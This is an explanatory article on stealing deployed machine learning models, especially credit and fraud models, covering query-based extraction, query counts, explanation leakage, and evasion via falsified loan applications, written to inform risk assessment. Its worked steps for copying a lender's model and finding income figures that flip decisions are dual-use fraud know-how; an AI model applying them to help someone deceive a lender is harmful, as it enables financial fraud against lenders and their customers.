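# Model theft: how deployed AI models are copied, and what a copy enables against financial systems

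## What counts as a copy, and what an attacker can see

Model theft means obtaining, without permission, a machine learning model that someone else has deployed, or a working approximation of it. A thief can do this without breaking into anything, by sending the model enough inputs, recording the outputs, and training a second model to reproduce them. For example, every loan application is an input to a bank's credit model, and every card payment is an input to a fraud model. An input whose output the sender sees is called a query, and theft by querying is called extraction. A thief can also take the model apart where its owner has installed it, for instance in a phone app, or copy it from the pipeline, meaning the data stores, training jobs, model registry, serving systems, suppliers and staff through which an organisation builds and runs the model.

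*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two motives for copying a model. The first is economic, since a copy spares the thief most of the cost of designing the model, collecting its data and training it. The second is reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy to attack the original. For a fraud or credit model, the second motive probably matters more, since an outsider usually wants the money that the model's decisions control.

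### The parts of a deployed model

Take an invented lender whose model is small enough to work out by hand. It estimates the probability p that an applicant will default:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 0.5

Here x1 is the applicant's scaled debt burden and x2 is the scaled declared income. Debt raises z and income lowers it. The lender approves a loan when p is below 0.20, or equivalently when z is below −1.386, the natural logarithm of 0.20/0.80.

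This model has four parts. The architecture is the form of the calculation, here a weighted sum of two inputs passed through an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability (statisticians call this logistic regression). The parameters, or weights, are the numbers 2, −3 and 0.5, which the lender fitted to past loans. The preprocessing is the code that turns an application form into x1 and x2. The decision threshold, 0.20, is a business choice that the lender can change without retraining the model. A large neural network has the same four parts, but with millions or billions of parameters instead of three.

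A thief who copies only the parameter file may find it nearly useless without knowing how the lender prepares the inputs. Suppose the lender computes x2 by dividing yearly income by 50,000. An applicant with x1 = 0.4 and an income of 50,000 then has x2 = 1, so z = −1.7, p is about 0.15, and the lender approves. A thief who has the three parameters but guesses a divisor of 100,000 gets x2 = 0.5 and a p of about 0.45, and wrongly predicts a refusal. If the thief enters the raw income, z falls to around −150,000, and the stolen model approves almost anyone with a salary. Real credit models often use dozens of derived inputs, some from outside data suppliers, and the thief could guess wrong on any of them.

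How much protection this gives is unclear. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) treat knowledge of the feature representation (the form in which inputs reach the model) as a separate assumption about the attacker, and they name finance among the fields where it matters. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker can usually infer a model's possible outputs by trying it, but that its exact inputs are harder to discover. Their preliminary work suggested that this was not a major obstacle, but they left a full study to others, and their experiments used images, where the inputs are simply pixels. Not knowing the scaling or the threshold mostly hinders an attacker who steals the model's files. Someone who queries the lender through the application form sends raw incomes and gets decisions back,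 so a model trained on those pairs reproduces the effects of both, even if the attacker never learns what they were.

### Three kinds of copy

The closest copy is an exact one, with the same architecture and the same parameters. An attacker can get one by copying the model's files, but generally not by querying the model, however much effort they put in, because networks with different parameters can produce identical outputs. A neural network consists of units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and a constant term and passes on the result. In the common ReLU type, a neuron passes on zero whenever its sum is negative. Doubling the constant term and all the weights going into a ReLU neuron, then halving the weights coming out, leaves every output of the network unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a layer. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that someone who sees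 only inputs and outputs can at best identify the family of networks that behave alike.

A member of that family is a functionally equivalent copy, which means it gives the same output as the target for every possible input, including inputs no customer would ever send. Whether two outputs count as the same depends on what the target reveals. The lender approves when 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 1.886 is below zero. Doubling the whole expression doesn't change who is approved, so an attacker who sees only decisions cannot tell the two versions apart. An attacker who sees p can, because the doubled version gives different probabilities.

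Vassilev and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a model that differs from the original but performs similarly at the task. They overstate how well models are protected when they report that extracting a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues proved NP-hardness for a related problem, checking whether two networks with known parameters behave identically. They also constructed artificial networks that take an exponential number of queries to copy. However, their working attack recovers ordinary two-layer networks by queries alone, provided the target returns its raw outputs at full numerical precision, so the hardness results give the owner of a small model little assurance.

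The third kind of copy is a surrogate that agrees with the target on most inputs. The attacker labels a set of inputs with the target's outputs and trains a new model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, a normal engineering technique when the owner of the model being copied permits it. Making a surrogate requires far less than making the other two kinds of copy, because the attacker does not have to know the target's architecture or solve for its parameters.

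There is also a limit to how closely they can match the target. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing, by giving the attacker the target's exact training set and training procedure and letting only the random elements of training differ. The copies matched the target on about 93% of ordinary test images, 67% of images altered to cause mistakes, and 60% of images of random noise. Fixing the starting values and the order of the training examples as well raised agreement on test images only to 93.7%. This is one small task, and the lender's model would behave differently. Training a logistic regression usually has a single best solution, so the same data would produce almost the same three parameters. The figures are more relevant to a lender or card company that uses a neural network.

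### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which a model gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share for which a copy gives the same output as the target, right or wrong. For an input x with true answer y, a copy's accuracy is the probability that copy(x) = y, and its fidelity is the probability that copy(x) = target(x). Both depend on the population from which x is drawn. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), a later paper on copying neural networks, uses the same distinction.

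An example with ten invented applicants shows how much the two can differ. It assumes we know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which no lender knows.

| Applicant | If given a loan | Lender's model | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repays | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | repays | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | repays | approve | approve | approve |
| 4 | repays | decline | decline | approve |
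| 5 | repays | decline | decline | approve |
| 6 | defaults | decline | decline | decline |
| 7 | defaults | decline | decline | decline |
| 8 | defaults | decline | approve | decline |
| 9 | defaults | approve | approve | decline |
| 10 | defaults | approve | approve | decline |

The lender's model is right about six of the ten applicants. Copy A matches the lender's model on nine (90% fidelity) but is right about only five (50% accuracy). Copy B is right about all ten (100% accuracy) but matches the lender's model on only six (60% fidelity). A rival lender would want copy B, but a fraudster would want copy A because it reproduces the lender's mistakes on applicants 9 and 10, who get loans and do not pay them back. Copy B rejects both applicants, so a fraudster using it would expect the lender to reject them too.

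A single fidelity figure can be very misleading when one output is rare. If a fraud model flags one payment in a hundred, a copy that never flags anything has a fidelity of 99%, even though it has learned nothing about which payments the model flags. A better measure for such a model is agreement on the flagged payments and on those close to the threshold, where an attacker will be working.

### What the attacker can see

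An attack is usually called white-box, grey-box or black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the system. Vassilev and colleagues define these terms in NIST AI 100-2 E2025, voluntary guidance published in March 2025. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, or has the whole model but not its training data.

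By that wording, a thief who steals the complete model but not its training data has only grey-box access. In the chapter on evasion, though, "white-box" means knowledge of the architecture and parameters alone. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, also leaves the training data out of its definition. This narrower meaning is the practical one, because anyone with the architecture and parameters can compute anything the model computes.

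Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Suppose an applicant with x1 = 0.4 earns 40,000 a year, so that x2 = 0.8. Then z = −1.1, p is about 0.25, and the lender declines the loan. If the applicant instead declares 45,000 and leaves the debt figure unchanged, x2 becomes 0.9, p drops to just under 0.20, and the lender approves the loan, even though the applicant's finances are the same.

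To find such a change efficiently, an attacker wants the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. For this applicant, p rises by about 0.37 per unit of x1 and falls by about 0.56 per unit of x2, so the attacker would falsify income. An attacker with white-box access can calculate these rates from the formula. One with query access to scores can estimate them by sending slightly different applications and comparing the results. If queries return only a hard label, meaning the decision without a score, the attacker sees no change until the decision flips. Vassilev and colleagues therefore divide black-box evasion into score-based and decision-based attacks.

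The white-box, grey-box and black-box categories are coarse for judging a particular deployment. The table below divides access into finer levels and applies each to the invented lender. Who has each level of access varies by firm, so the second column describes a plausible arrangement, which an assessor should check against the lender's own access records.

| What the attacker sees | Who normally has it | What the attacker can compute |
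|---|---|---|
| Hard label: approve or decline | Any applicant; brokers, across many clients | With enough varied applications, the line 2·x1 − 3·x2 = −1.886 that divides approvals from refusals; the parameters only up to a common factor |
| Rounded score, such as p to the nearest 0.1 | Brokers, comparison sites, customers shown a risk band | A range for z with each query (a reported 0.3 puts z between about −1.10 and −0.62), hence parameters within a margin that narrows as queries accumulate |
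| Full score: p to many decimals | Loan officers' software, business partners connected to the scoring service | z itself, as ln(p/(1 − p)); three well-chosen queries give three equations and all three parameters |
| Explanation: which inputs counted, and how much | Declined applicants, in words; staff and reviewers, in numbers | From words, the direction of an effect and perhaps the order of importance; from numbers, often the parameters themselves |
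| Architecture | Data scientists, model validators, the software supplier; sometimes readers of published documentation | No decisions by itself; with query results, the right form of equation to fit |
| Training data | The data science team, data suppliers, the hosting company | A retrained model that agrees on most inputs, without a single query |
| Parameters | Engineers and administrators of the serving system, the hosting company; anyone with the device, if the model runs on one | With the architecture and preprocessing: every output and every gradient, offline |

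The steps in the table are not equally large. For the lender's formula, an attacker who sees the full score can already solve for the parameters, and everything below that in the table adds little beyond the preprocessing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, report that this equation-solving takes one to four queries per parameter for linear models. With a deep network, an attacker who sees the scores can still be very far from having the parameters.

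An attacker can also combine knowledge from different rows. *Beyond Slow Signs* notes that an attacker can often train a surrogate without knowing the target's architecture, but that earlier work found higher fidelity when the attacker knew it. For example, a broker's record of a lender's past decisions becomes more useful if a former employee mentions which kind of model the lender runs.

Applicants have slightly less access than the first row suggests. MITRE distinguishes direct access to a model's programming interface from indirect access through a product that uses the model, and applicants have only the indirect kind. A refusal may come from the model, a fixed rule such as a minimum age, or a human reviewer, and the letter may not make clear which. This ambiguity raises the number of applications an attacker needs. But MITRE warns that products sometimes reveal details of the model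 or its outputs in logs or metadata, which may give an applicant the access described several rows further down, more than the lender intended.

### The order of an assessment

An assessor does best to follow the order of an attack, starting with the routes to a copy. For each row of the table, this means naming the insiders, suppliers and customers it applies to. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) is not enough to complete this list, because it leaves conventional attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to other security frameworks, and such attacks can be used to steal a parameter file.

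An attacker who has a copy can test false applications on it in private, and MITRE observes that testing against an offline copy is hard to detect. The usefulness of these tests depends on transfer, which is when an input designed on one model also succeeds against the target. Applications that pass on a copy with poor fidelity near the threshold may fail at the real lender.

Harm depends on how the copy is used, so the assessor estimates what a successful evasion is worth, how often the attacker could repeat it, and what other checks stand between an approval and the money leaving the account. The assessor should consider defences only after this step, since a limit on queries does not protect a lender from a hosting company that can read the parameters. Finally, the assessor weighs the cheapest remaining route to a good enough copy against the loss that copy would make possible.

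## Estimating how many queries it takes to copy a model

The number of queries an attacker needs depends mostly on the type of model and on what each answer reveals. Copying a logistic model that returns exact scores takes about one query per parameter, while copying a small neural network that returns only labels has taken researchers billions of queries. In most published experiments, the attacker could send any input, as often as they liked, to a model that didn't change. A loan applicant can't do that, so the counts need adjusting before they apply to a lender.

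### Solving for a logistic model

A logistic model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, one weight for each feature plus the constant term. An attacker can convert each exact score p into z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives one linear equation in those unknowns. They can solve for all the unknowns with d + 1 equations, as long as the inputs differ enough to make the equations independent. With two features, for instance, the three inputs must not lie on one straight line.

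The invented lender has two features, so three queries will do:

| Input (x1, x2) | Score returned | z | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | constant = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | first weight + constant = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0759 | −2.5 | second weight + constant = −2.5 |

Subtracting the constant from the other two lines gives weights of 2 and −3, which are the lender's own parameters.

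Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, ran this attack on logistic models they had trained on public data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than a billionth. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. This price does not depend on how much data the target was trained on. A logistic model that chooses among c classes has c·(d + 1) parameters, and that many queries again gave a perfect copy. The largest such model took 650 queries.

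*TabKD*, a 2026 paper on copying models of tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a loan book), describes equation solving as needing exponentially many queries when there are many inputs. This is wrong for logistic models, where each extra feature adds only one query, or c parameters in a multiclass model with c classes.

### What rounding changes

If the lender rounds its scores to two decimals, the same three queries return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.08. The calculation then gives a constant of about 0.49 and weights of about 1.95 and −2.93. For an applicant with x1 = 0.4, the lender's real cut-off is an income of about 44,770, and the copy puts it at about 45,310. At that level of debt, the two models disagree only about applicants who declare an income between those two figures. A fraudster who relied on this copy would declare a few hundred more than necessary and still get the loan.

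The effect of rounding depends on where the attacker queries. An error in p becomes an error in z of roughly that size divided by p(1 − p), so a rounding error of 0.005 moves z by about 0.02 when p is 0.62, but by about 0.07 when p is 0.92. If the attacker measures the first weight by sending (0.4, 1) and (0.5, 1), the rounded scores are 0.15 and 0.18, and the weight comes out as 2.18. If they send (0.3, 1) and (0.4, 1) instead, the scores are 0.13 and 0.15, and the weight comes out as 1.66. The attacker can reduce these errors by spacing the queries more widely or sending more of them.

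Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the probabilities that multiclass logistic models return. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels alone. A lender that reports whole percentages is rounding to two decimals, which probably gives it little protection.

### When the model returns only a decision

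If the model returns only labels, the attacker searches for the point where the decision flips. Suppose they fix the lender's debt input at 0 and vary the declared income between 0 and 50,000, halving the range with each query. After ten queries, they know the cut-off (31,438) to within about 50. A second search, with the debt input at 1 and a range of 0 to 100,000, takes eleven queries and finds a cut-off near 64,770. These two points determine the line that separates the two decisions, so the attacker can predict the decision for any applicant. This took 21 queries instead of three, plus a few to check the ends of the ranges.

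Lowd and Meek introduced this kind of line search in 2005 for any model that separates two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their logistic models, it took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as equation solving.

Another method, adaptive retraining, needs fewer queries. The attacker trains a rough copy on a few random queries, finds the inputs whose predictions are least certain, queries those, and trains again. This took 827 queries on average to produce copies that matched the target on more than 99% of inputs. For multiclass models, it took 26,000 queries on average to pass 99.9%, about 100 times as many as when the attacker can see the scores. Hiding the scores raises the number of queries needed to copy a logistic model, but the attack still works if queries are cheap.

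### Recovering a decision tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which holds the output. Equation solving fails on a tree because the score is constant within each leaf and jumps between leaves. Tramèr and colleagues instead treated each distinct score as a label for the leaf that produced it.

In a small invented example, a decision tree gives a default probability of 0.31 to anyone with an income below 30,000. Everyone else gets 0.22 if their debt input is at least 0.5, and 0.08 otherwise. The attacker starts with an income of 40,000 and a debt input of 0.4, and sees 0.08. Lowering the income to zero changes the score to 0.31, so there must be a split in between, and a binary search finds it at 30,000. With the income back at 40,000, raising the debt input to 1 changes the score to 0.22, and another search finds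 the split at 0.5. The attacker now knows the conditions for the first leaf and has an input that reaches each of the other two. They repeat the procedure from those inputs until no search finds a new leaf.

This method can fail when two leaves have the same score. If the low-income leaf also returned 0.08, the attacker could see no change and miss the split. Some services made this problem easier to avoid by accepting queries with blank fields. The service answered from the point in the tree where it needed the missing field, so the attacker could map the tree from the top down.

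The researchers tested both versions on BigML, a commercial prediction service. They trained a tree on German Credit, a public data set of 1,000 records, and attacked it from a second account. The tree had 26 leaves, two of which shared a label and a score. The basic attack recovered the tree exactly with 1,722 queries, and the version with blank fields took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes.

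Across the eight public trees tested, the version of the attack that used blank fields took between 17 and 100 queries per leaf. Without blank fields, the attack took up to 318 queries per leaf. That was for the largest tree, which had 318 leaves and took about 101,000 queries. Duplicate scores hindered the attack more than tree size did. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct outputs, and the basic attack matched it on 92% of test inputs and 86% of random ones. Rounding creates more duplicates, so it protects some trees better than it protects logistic models. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on several of the classification trees, but it didn't protect trees that predict an amount, because the amount itself identifies the leaf.

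### Recovering a neural network from its kinks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along a straight line through the input space, its output is a series of straight segments whose slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can work out the weights from these changes in slope.

For example, suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 0.5), and the network multiplies the result by five before adding it to the score. The neuron switches at the point (0.5, 0.5). If the attacker moves through that point along x1, the slope of the score changes by 10. Along x2 it changes by 15. The ratio between the two weights is therefore 2 to 3, but their signs are still unknown. When the attacker increases both inputs together, the slope changes by 5. It would change by 25 if the weights had the same sign, so the signs are opposite. The location of the kink gives the constant term.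 The attacker still doesn't know which side of the kink is the "on" side, and settles this for each neuron with further queries.

Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output). Once they had the first layer's weights, they found the last layer's by solving another set of linear equations. Deeper networks are harder because the kinks from different layers are mixed together, and the attacker can't directly set the inputs of the later layers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov solved this by recovering the first layer, subtracting its effect, and then attacking the next layer in the same way.

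| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter | Match with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 12,500 | 150,000 | 12 | Same label on 100% of test images |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | 12 | Same label on 99.98% of test images |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 | Outputs within 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
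| Carlini and colleagues | 2 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 92 | Outputs within 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Carlini and colleagues | 3 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 206 | Outputs within 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. The attacks need 64-bit outputs because the attacker measures slopes by comparing outputs at nearly identical inputs. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise or returning only the label easily breaks their attack.

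### Training a surrogate instead

An attacker who can't recover a model exactly can still train a surrogate, which takes far fewer queries when the model is large. The largest target that Jagielski and colleagues copied this way was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. Their best surrogate reached a top-5 fidelity of 88% with about 130,000 queries and 96% with 1.3 million. Top-5 fidelity is a looser measure that considers the five highest-ranked classes. Exact recovery of a network with only 12,500 parameters took about as many queries as the smaller of these attacks.

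Unlabelled data can replace many of the queries. In a second experiment by the same researchers, the attacker had the target's training images without their labels and could query only a few of them. The training method, MixMatch, predicts labels for the rest and trains on those as well. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 250 queries produced a surrogate with 96.4% fidelity, while ordinary training on 4,000 queried images reached only 94.7%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, MixMatch reached 88.8% with 250 queries and 94.0% with 4,000. This setup favours the attacker, since few outsiders have the target's own training inputs. The closest equivalent in lending is probably a broker with thousands of old applications on file.

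Copying a network also takes far fewer queries when it returns scores. Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 2,225 parameters by fitting a network of the same shape to its scores. With 11,125 queries, five per parameter, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs. With only labels, they used 100 queries per parameter, or 108,200 per network on average, and reached 99.2% agreement. Adaptive retraining, which had worked well on logistic models, was hardly better than random queries here.

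A copy with high fidelity on ordinary inputs may be considerably worse near the threshold. When researchers tested copies of multiclass logistic models made from labels, the copies matched the originals better on held-out real records than on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. The researchers attributed this to real records lying mostly far from the boundary between classes.

### Deeper networks and labels only: 2025 and 2026

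Later work has removed some of the limits of the 2020 attacks. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that existing methods for networks with visible scores could not recover weights beyond the third hidden layer. Its improved method goes deeper, but the buildup of small numerical errors from layer to layer remains the main obstacle to a complete attack.

More significantly, researchers can now recover some networks from labels alone. The attacker finds inputs where the label flips, much as in the search for the lender's cut-off, and then follows the boundary between the two labels. The boundary is made up of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can measure the boundary's direction on both sides of many bends, work out which bends belong to the same neuron, and use those bends to calculate the neuron's weights.

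Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others published a version of this attack in 2025 for which the work required grows polynomially (as a fixed power of the network's size) instead of exponentially. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, then showed that the growth isn't always polynomial. Even one neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, because it produces hardly any bends. Finding inputs where it switches becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They proposed recovering its weights from the next layer instead.

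A year later, the same team published *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), which describes what they believe is the first complete attack of this kind on trained networks. They attacked networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on. The copies agreed with their targets on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, and a neuron that stays off for noise might switch on for a real picture.

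The four-layer networks took about 5.3 billion queries each, and the six-layer ones about 106 billion. At a thousand queries per second, the four-layer attack would take two months and the six-layer attack more than three years. Nearly all of the queries went to collecting the bends, at roughly 265,000 per bend. Much of this is due to the 784 pixels in each image, since the attacker runs a separate search for each input to find the direction of the boundary. A credit model with 30 inputs might take fewer queries. If the number fell in proportion to the inputs, the four-layer attack would take around 200 million, which is still far too many to send as loan applications.

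Other recent work mostly reduces the computation. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the step that groups bends by neuron, which makes extraction several orders of magnitude faster on small networks. The attacker still has to query the model for the answers. All of the attacks above also assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), both from September, address the case where the attacker doesn't know it.

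### Boosted trees and other tabular models

Many credit and fraud models are boosted trees. Boosting trains a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and adds up their outputs. This weakens the leaf-by-leaf attack because a score no longer identifies one leaf. A model with 100 trees of eight leaves each has only 800 leaves, but an input lands in one leaf of every tree, so there are up to 8^100 possible combinations. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues suspected that models made of many trees would resist extraction better, but they didn't test this.

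The number of unknowns is still modest, so the combinations alone don't make exact recovery impossible. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives algorithms that reconstruct single trees, random forests and boosted trees with provably perfect fidelity. The algorithms use counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what change would have reversed the decision. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, reports that one such attack recovers trees exactly with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 method in many settings. The next section covers what explanations reveal.

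An attacker without explanations to work from would probably train a surrogate, which can be difficult for tabular models. *TabKD* notes that most methods for copying a model without real data come from image recognition. They generate artificial queries by following the target's gradients, but a tree model has no useful gradients because its output changes in jumps. Tabular records also mix amounts, categories and yes/no fields. According to the paper, an earlier tabular method, TabExtractor, tends to generate too narrow a range of queries when there are many features, so it misses how features act in combination.

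### When each query is an application or a payment

None of the experiments above used live loan applications or card payments. The following is inferred from how the attacks work and how lenders and card issuers usually operate.

The attacks assume that the attacker knows the features. An attacker who knows them but not how the lender transforms them may be able to work out the transformation. Amazon's prediction service turned categories into yes/no inputs and sorted amounts into bands before passing them to its logistic models. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bands by line search and then solved for the weights. For a model with more than 100 features after this conversion, the attack took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. An attacker who is unsure of the model type can fit several types to the same answers and keep the one that predicts best.

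Copying a model is harder when it uses inputs that the applicant never sees. Suppose the lender adds a credit-file score x3 with a weight of 1.5, and the attacker's own x3 is 0.4. If x3 stays fixed and the attacker can see exact scores, equation solving still returns the correct weights for debt and income, but it returns a constant of 1.1 instead of 0.5. The copy is then correct only for people with the same x3 as the attacker. If the attacker uses several identities, x3 varies from query to query and acts like noise. It may change even for one person, since a formal application often leaves a mark on the credit file. The problem is worse for card payments, because a fraud model typically looks at recent spending, which every test payment changes.

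The assumption that an attacker can choose any input fails more clearly. A loan applicant can't declare an income of zero to isolate the model's constant term, or expect a decision on a form with blank fields. Nor can they vary their income by a billionth, as exact recovery of a neural network requires. They can state a larger change, but the lender may ask for payslips. A card user can choose the amount, the shop and the time of day, but pays for each test and may lose the use of the card when the model flags a payment. If the model flags one payment in a hundred, the attacker learns very little about where the threshold is from most ordinary payments.

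The attacks also depend on the same input getting the same answer each time, and a human reviewer or a random check can change the answer. Suppose one decision in twenty differs from the model's own output. A ten-step binary search then has only a 60% chance of getting ten correct answers, and one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to 93%, but only if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a reviewer who rejects an application once will probably reject it again. These errors should affect surrogates less, because a few wrong labels among hundreds rarely change the fit much.

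Finally, the model has to stay the same until the attacker finishes. Suppose the invented lender lowers its threshold from 0.20 to 0.15 between the two line searches described earlier. The first search still finds a cut-off of about 31,440, but the second now finds 70,580 instead of 64,770. The attacker concludes that debt counts 0.78 times as much as income, when the true ratio is 0.67, and the copy matches neither version of the model. This risk is greatest for slow attacks, such as those that query the model by submitting applications.

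A logistic credit model with 30 features has 31 parameters. At the rates in the 2016 experiments, copying it with 99% fidelity would take around 620 label-only queries by adaptive retraining, and copying it almost exactly would take around 1,550 by line search. Ten people who each applied once a week would need more than a year to make 620 queries, even if the lender had no limits on repeat applications and checked nothing. By then the lender may well have retrained the model. On these figures, an individual applicant is unlikely to copy even a simple credit model, though they might find the cut-off for their own case with a handful of applications.

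Other people can query under much better conditions. Some lenders offer an online eligibility check that gives an instant answer without a formal application, so each query takes little effort. Lenders that set interest rates by risk also reveal something close to a rounded score with every quote. A broker may collect 620 decisions through normal business but can't choose the inputs, so the broker's copy would probably be least accurate near the threshold. Lenders are most exposed to a business partner with a direct connection to the scoring service, who can set every input and see full scores. With that access to the lender in this example, a partner would need only 31 queries.

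## What explanations of decisions reveal about the model

Lenders often have to tell applicants why they refused credit, and the explanation can reveal far more about the model than the refusal does. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the score. The simplest is the gradient. A counterfactual is the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Stated reasons name the main factors in words, such as "length of employment". For a linear model, a single gradient or counterfactual can be enough to predict every decision, while stated reasons reveal much less.

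### Gradients and attributions

The gradient of the invented lender's z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 0.5 is the same everywhere, and its components are the two weights, (2, −3). If the lender reports the gradient of p instead, the attacker needs one more step. For the applicant at (0.4, 0.8), p is 0.25 and its gradient is about (0.375, −0.562). Dividing that gradient by p(1 − p), about 0.187, gives the weights 2 and −3. The score also gives z = −1.1, so the constant must be 0.5. The attacker gets all three parameters from one answer, whereas equation solving needed three answers.

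Many firms use an attribution method called SHAP, which divides the score among the inputs. For a linear model, an input's share of z is usually its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average is (0.3, 1.0). An applicant at (0.5, 0.3) gets 0.4 for debt and 2.1 for income, and one at (0.4, 0.8) gets 0.2 and 0.6. Between the two, the debt input falls by 0.1 and its share falls by 0.2, so its weight is 2. The same calculation for income gives −3. An attacker can therefore work out both weights from two explanations, even without knowing the average.

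Milli, Schmidt and colleagues extended this to neural networks in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). They proved that an attacker can recover a network with one hidden layer of h neurons from roughly h·log(h) gradients, however many inputs it has. A gradient contains one number per input, so gradients reduce the number of queries needed by a factor of roughly the number of inputs. That suggests a reduction of about 30 times for a credit model with 30 inputs, much less than for an image model with hundreds of pixels.

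They also trained copies of image classifiers to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small network reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For two larger networks trained on colour photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over slightly altered inputs, a common way to make explanations easier to read, gave almost no protection.

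### One counterfactual and a straight boundary

An applicant at (0.5, 0.3) has an income of 15,000. Here z is 0.6 and p is about 0.65, so the lender refuses. The lender tells the applicant that the nearest point it would have approved is (0.194, 0.758), which means an income of about 37,900 and much less debt.

The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. The displacement from the application to the suggested point is (−0.306, 0.458), a ratio of −2 to 3, so the boundary has the form 2·x1 − 3·x2 = constant. The suggested point lies on the boundary, so the constant is 2(0.194) − 3(0.758), or −1.886. This equation describes the lender's whole boundary, which took 21 queries to find from decisions alone.

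This calculation depends on how the lender measures "nearest". Here the lender uses straight-line distance between scaled inputs, so the attacker has to know the scaling. An attacker who sees only raw incomes could instead ask for a second counterfactual from a different starting point, then draw the line through the two suggested points.

A lender could instead look for the smallest total change, adding up the changes to each input. That change alters only the input with the largest weight. The lender would tell the same applicant that they need an income of about 48,100 with their debt unchanged. This gives the attacker a point on the boundary but not the boundary's slope.

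Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is always enough to determine the boundary of a linear model when the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. With measures such as the total change across all inputs, an attacker needs at most d + 1 counterfactuals for a model with d inputs. Some lenders might add a safety margin to their advice, so that an applicant who falls slightly short of it still gets the loan. The attacker then has to send an ordinary query with each counterfactual query.

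These results also apply to logistic regression. For the 30-feature credit model in the previous section, an attacker would need at most 31 counterfactuals instead of around 620 decisions. Ten people applying once a week could collect them in about a month. However, the proofs assume that the attacker can enter any number for any input and that the lender returns the exact minimum change.

### Curved boundaries and tree models

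With a nonlinear model, a counterfactual shows the position and direction of the boundary at only one point. Suppose the lender's model also adds 4·(x1 − 0.6) to z whenever the debt input is above 0.6. The applicant at (0.5, 0.3) gets the same counterfactual as before, and the attacker draws the same straight line. For someone with a debt input of 0.8, the copy's income cut-off is about 58,100, but the real one is about 71,400. The lender would refuse a fraudster who relied on the copy and declared 60,000.

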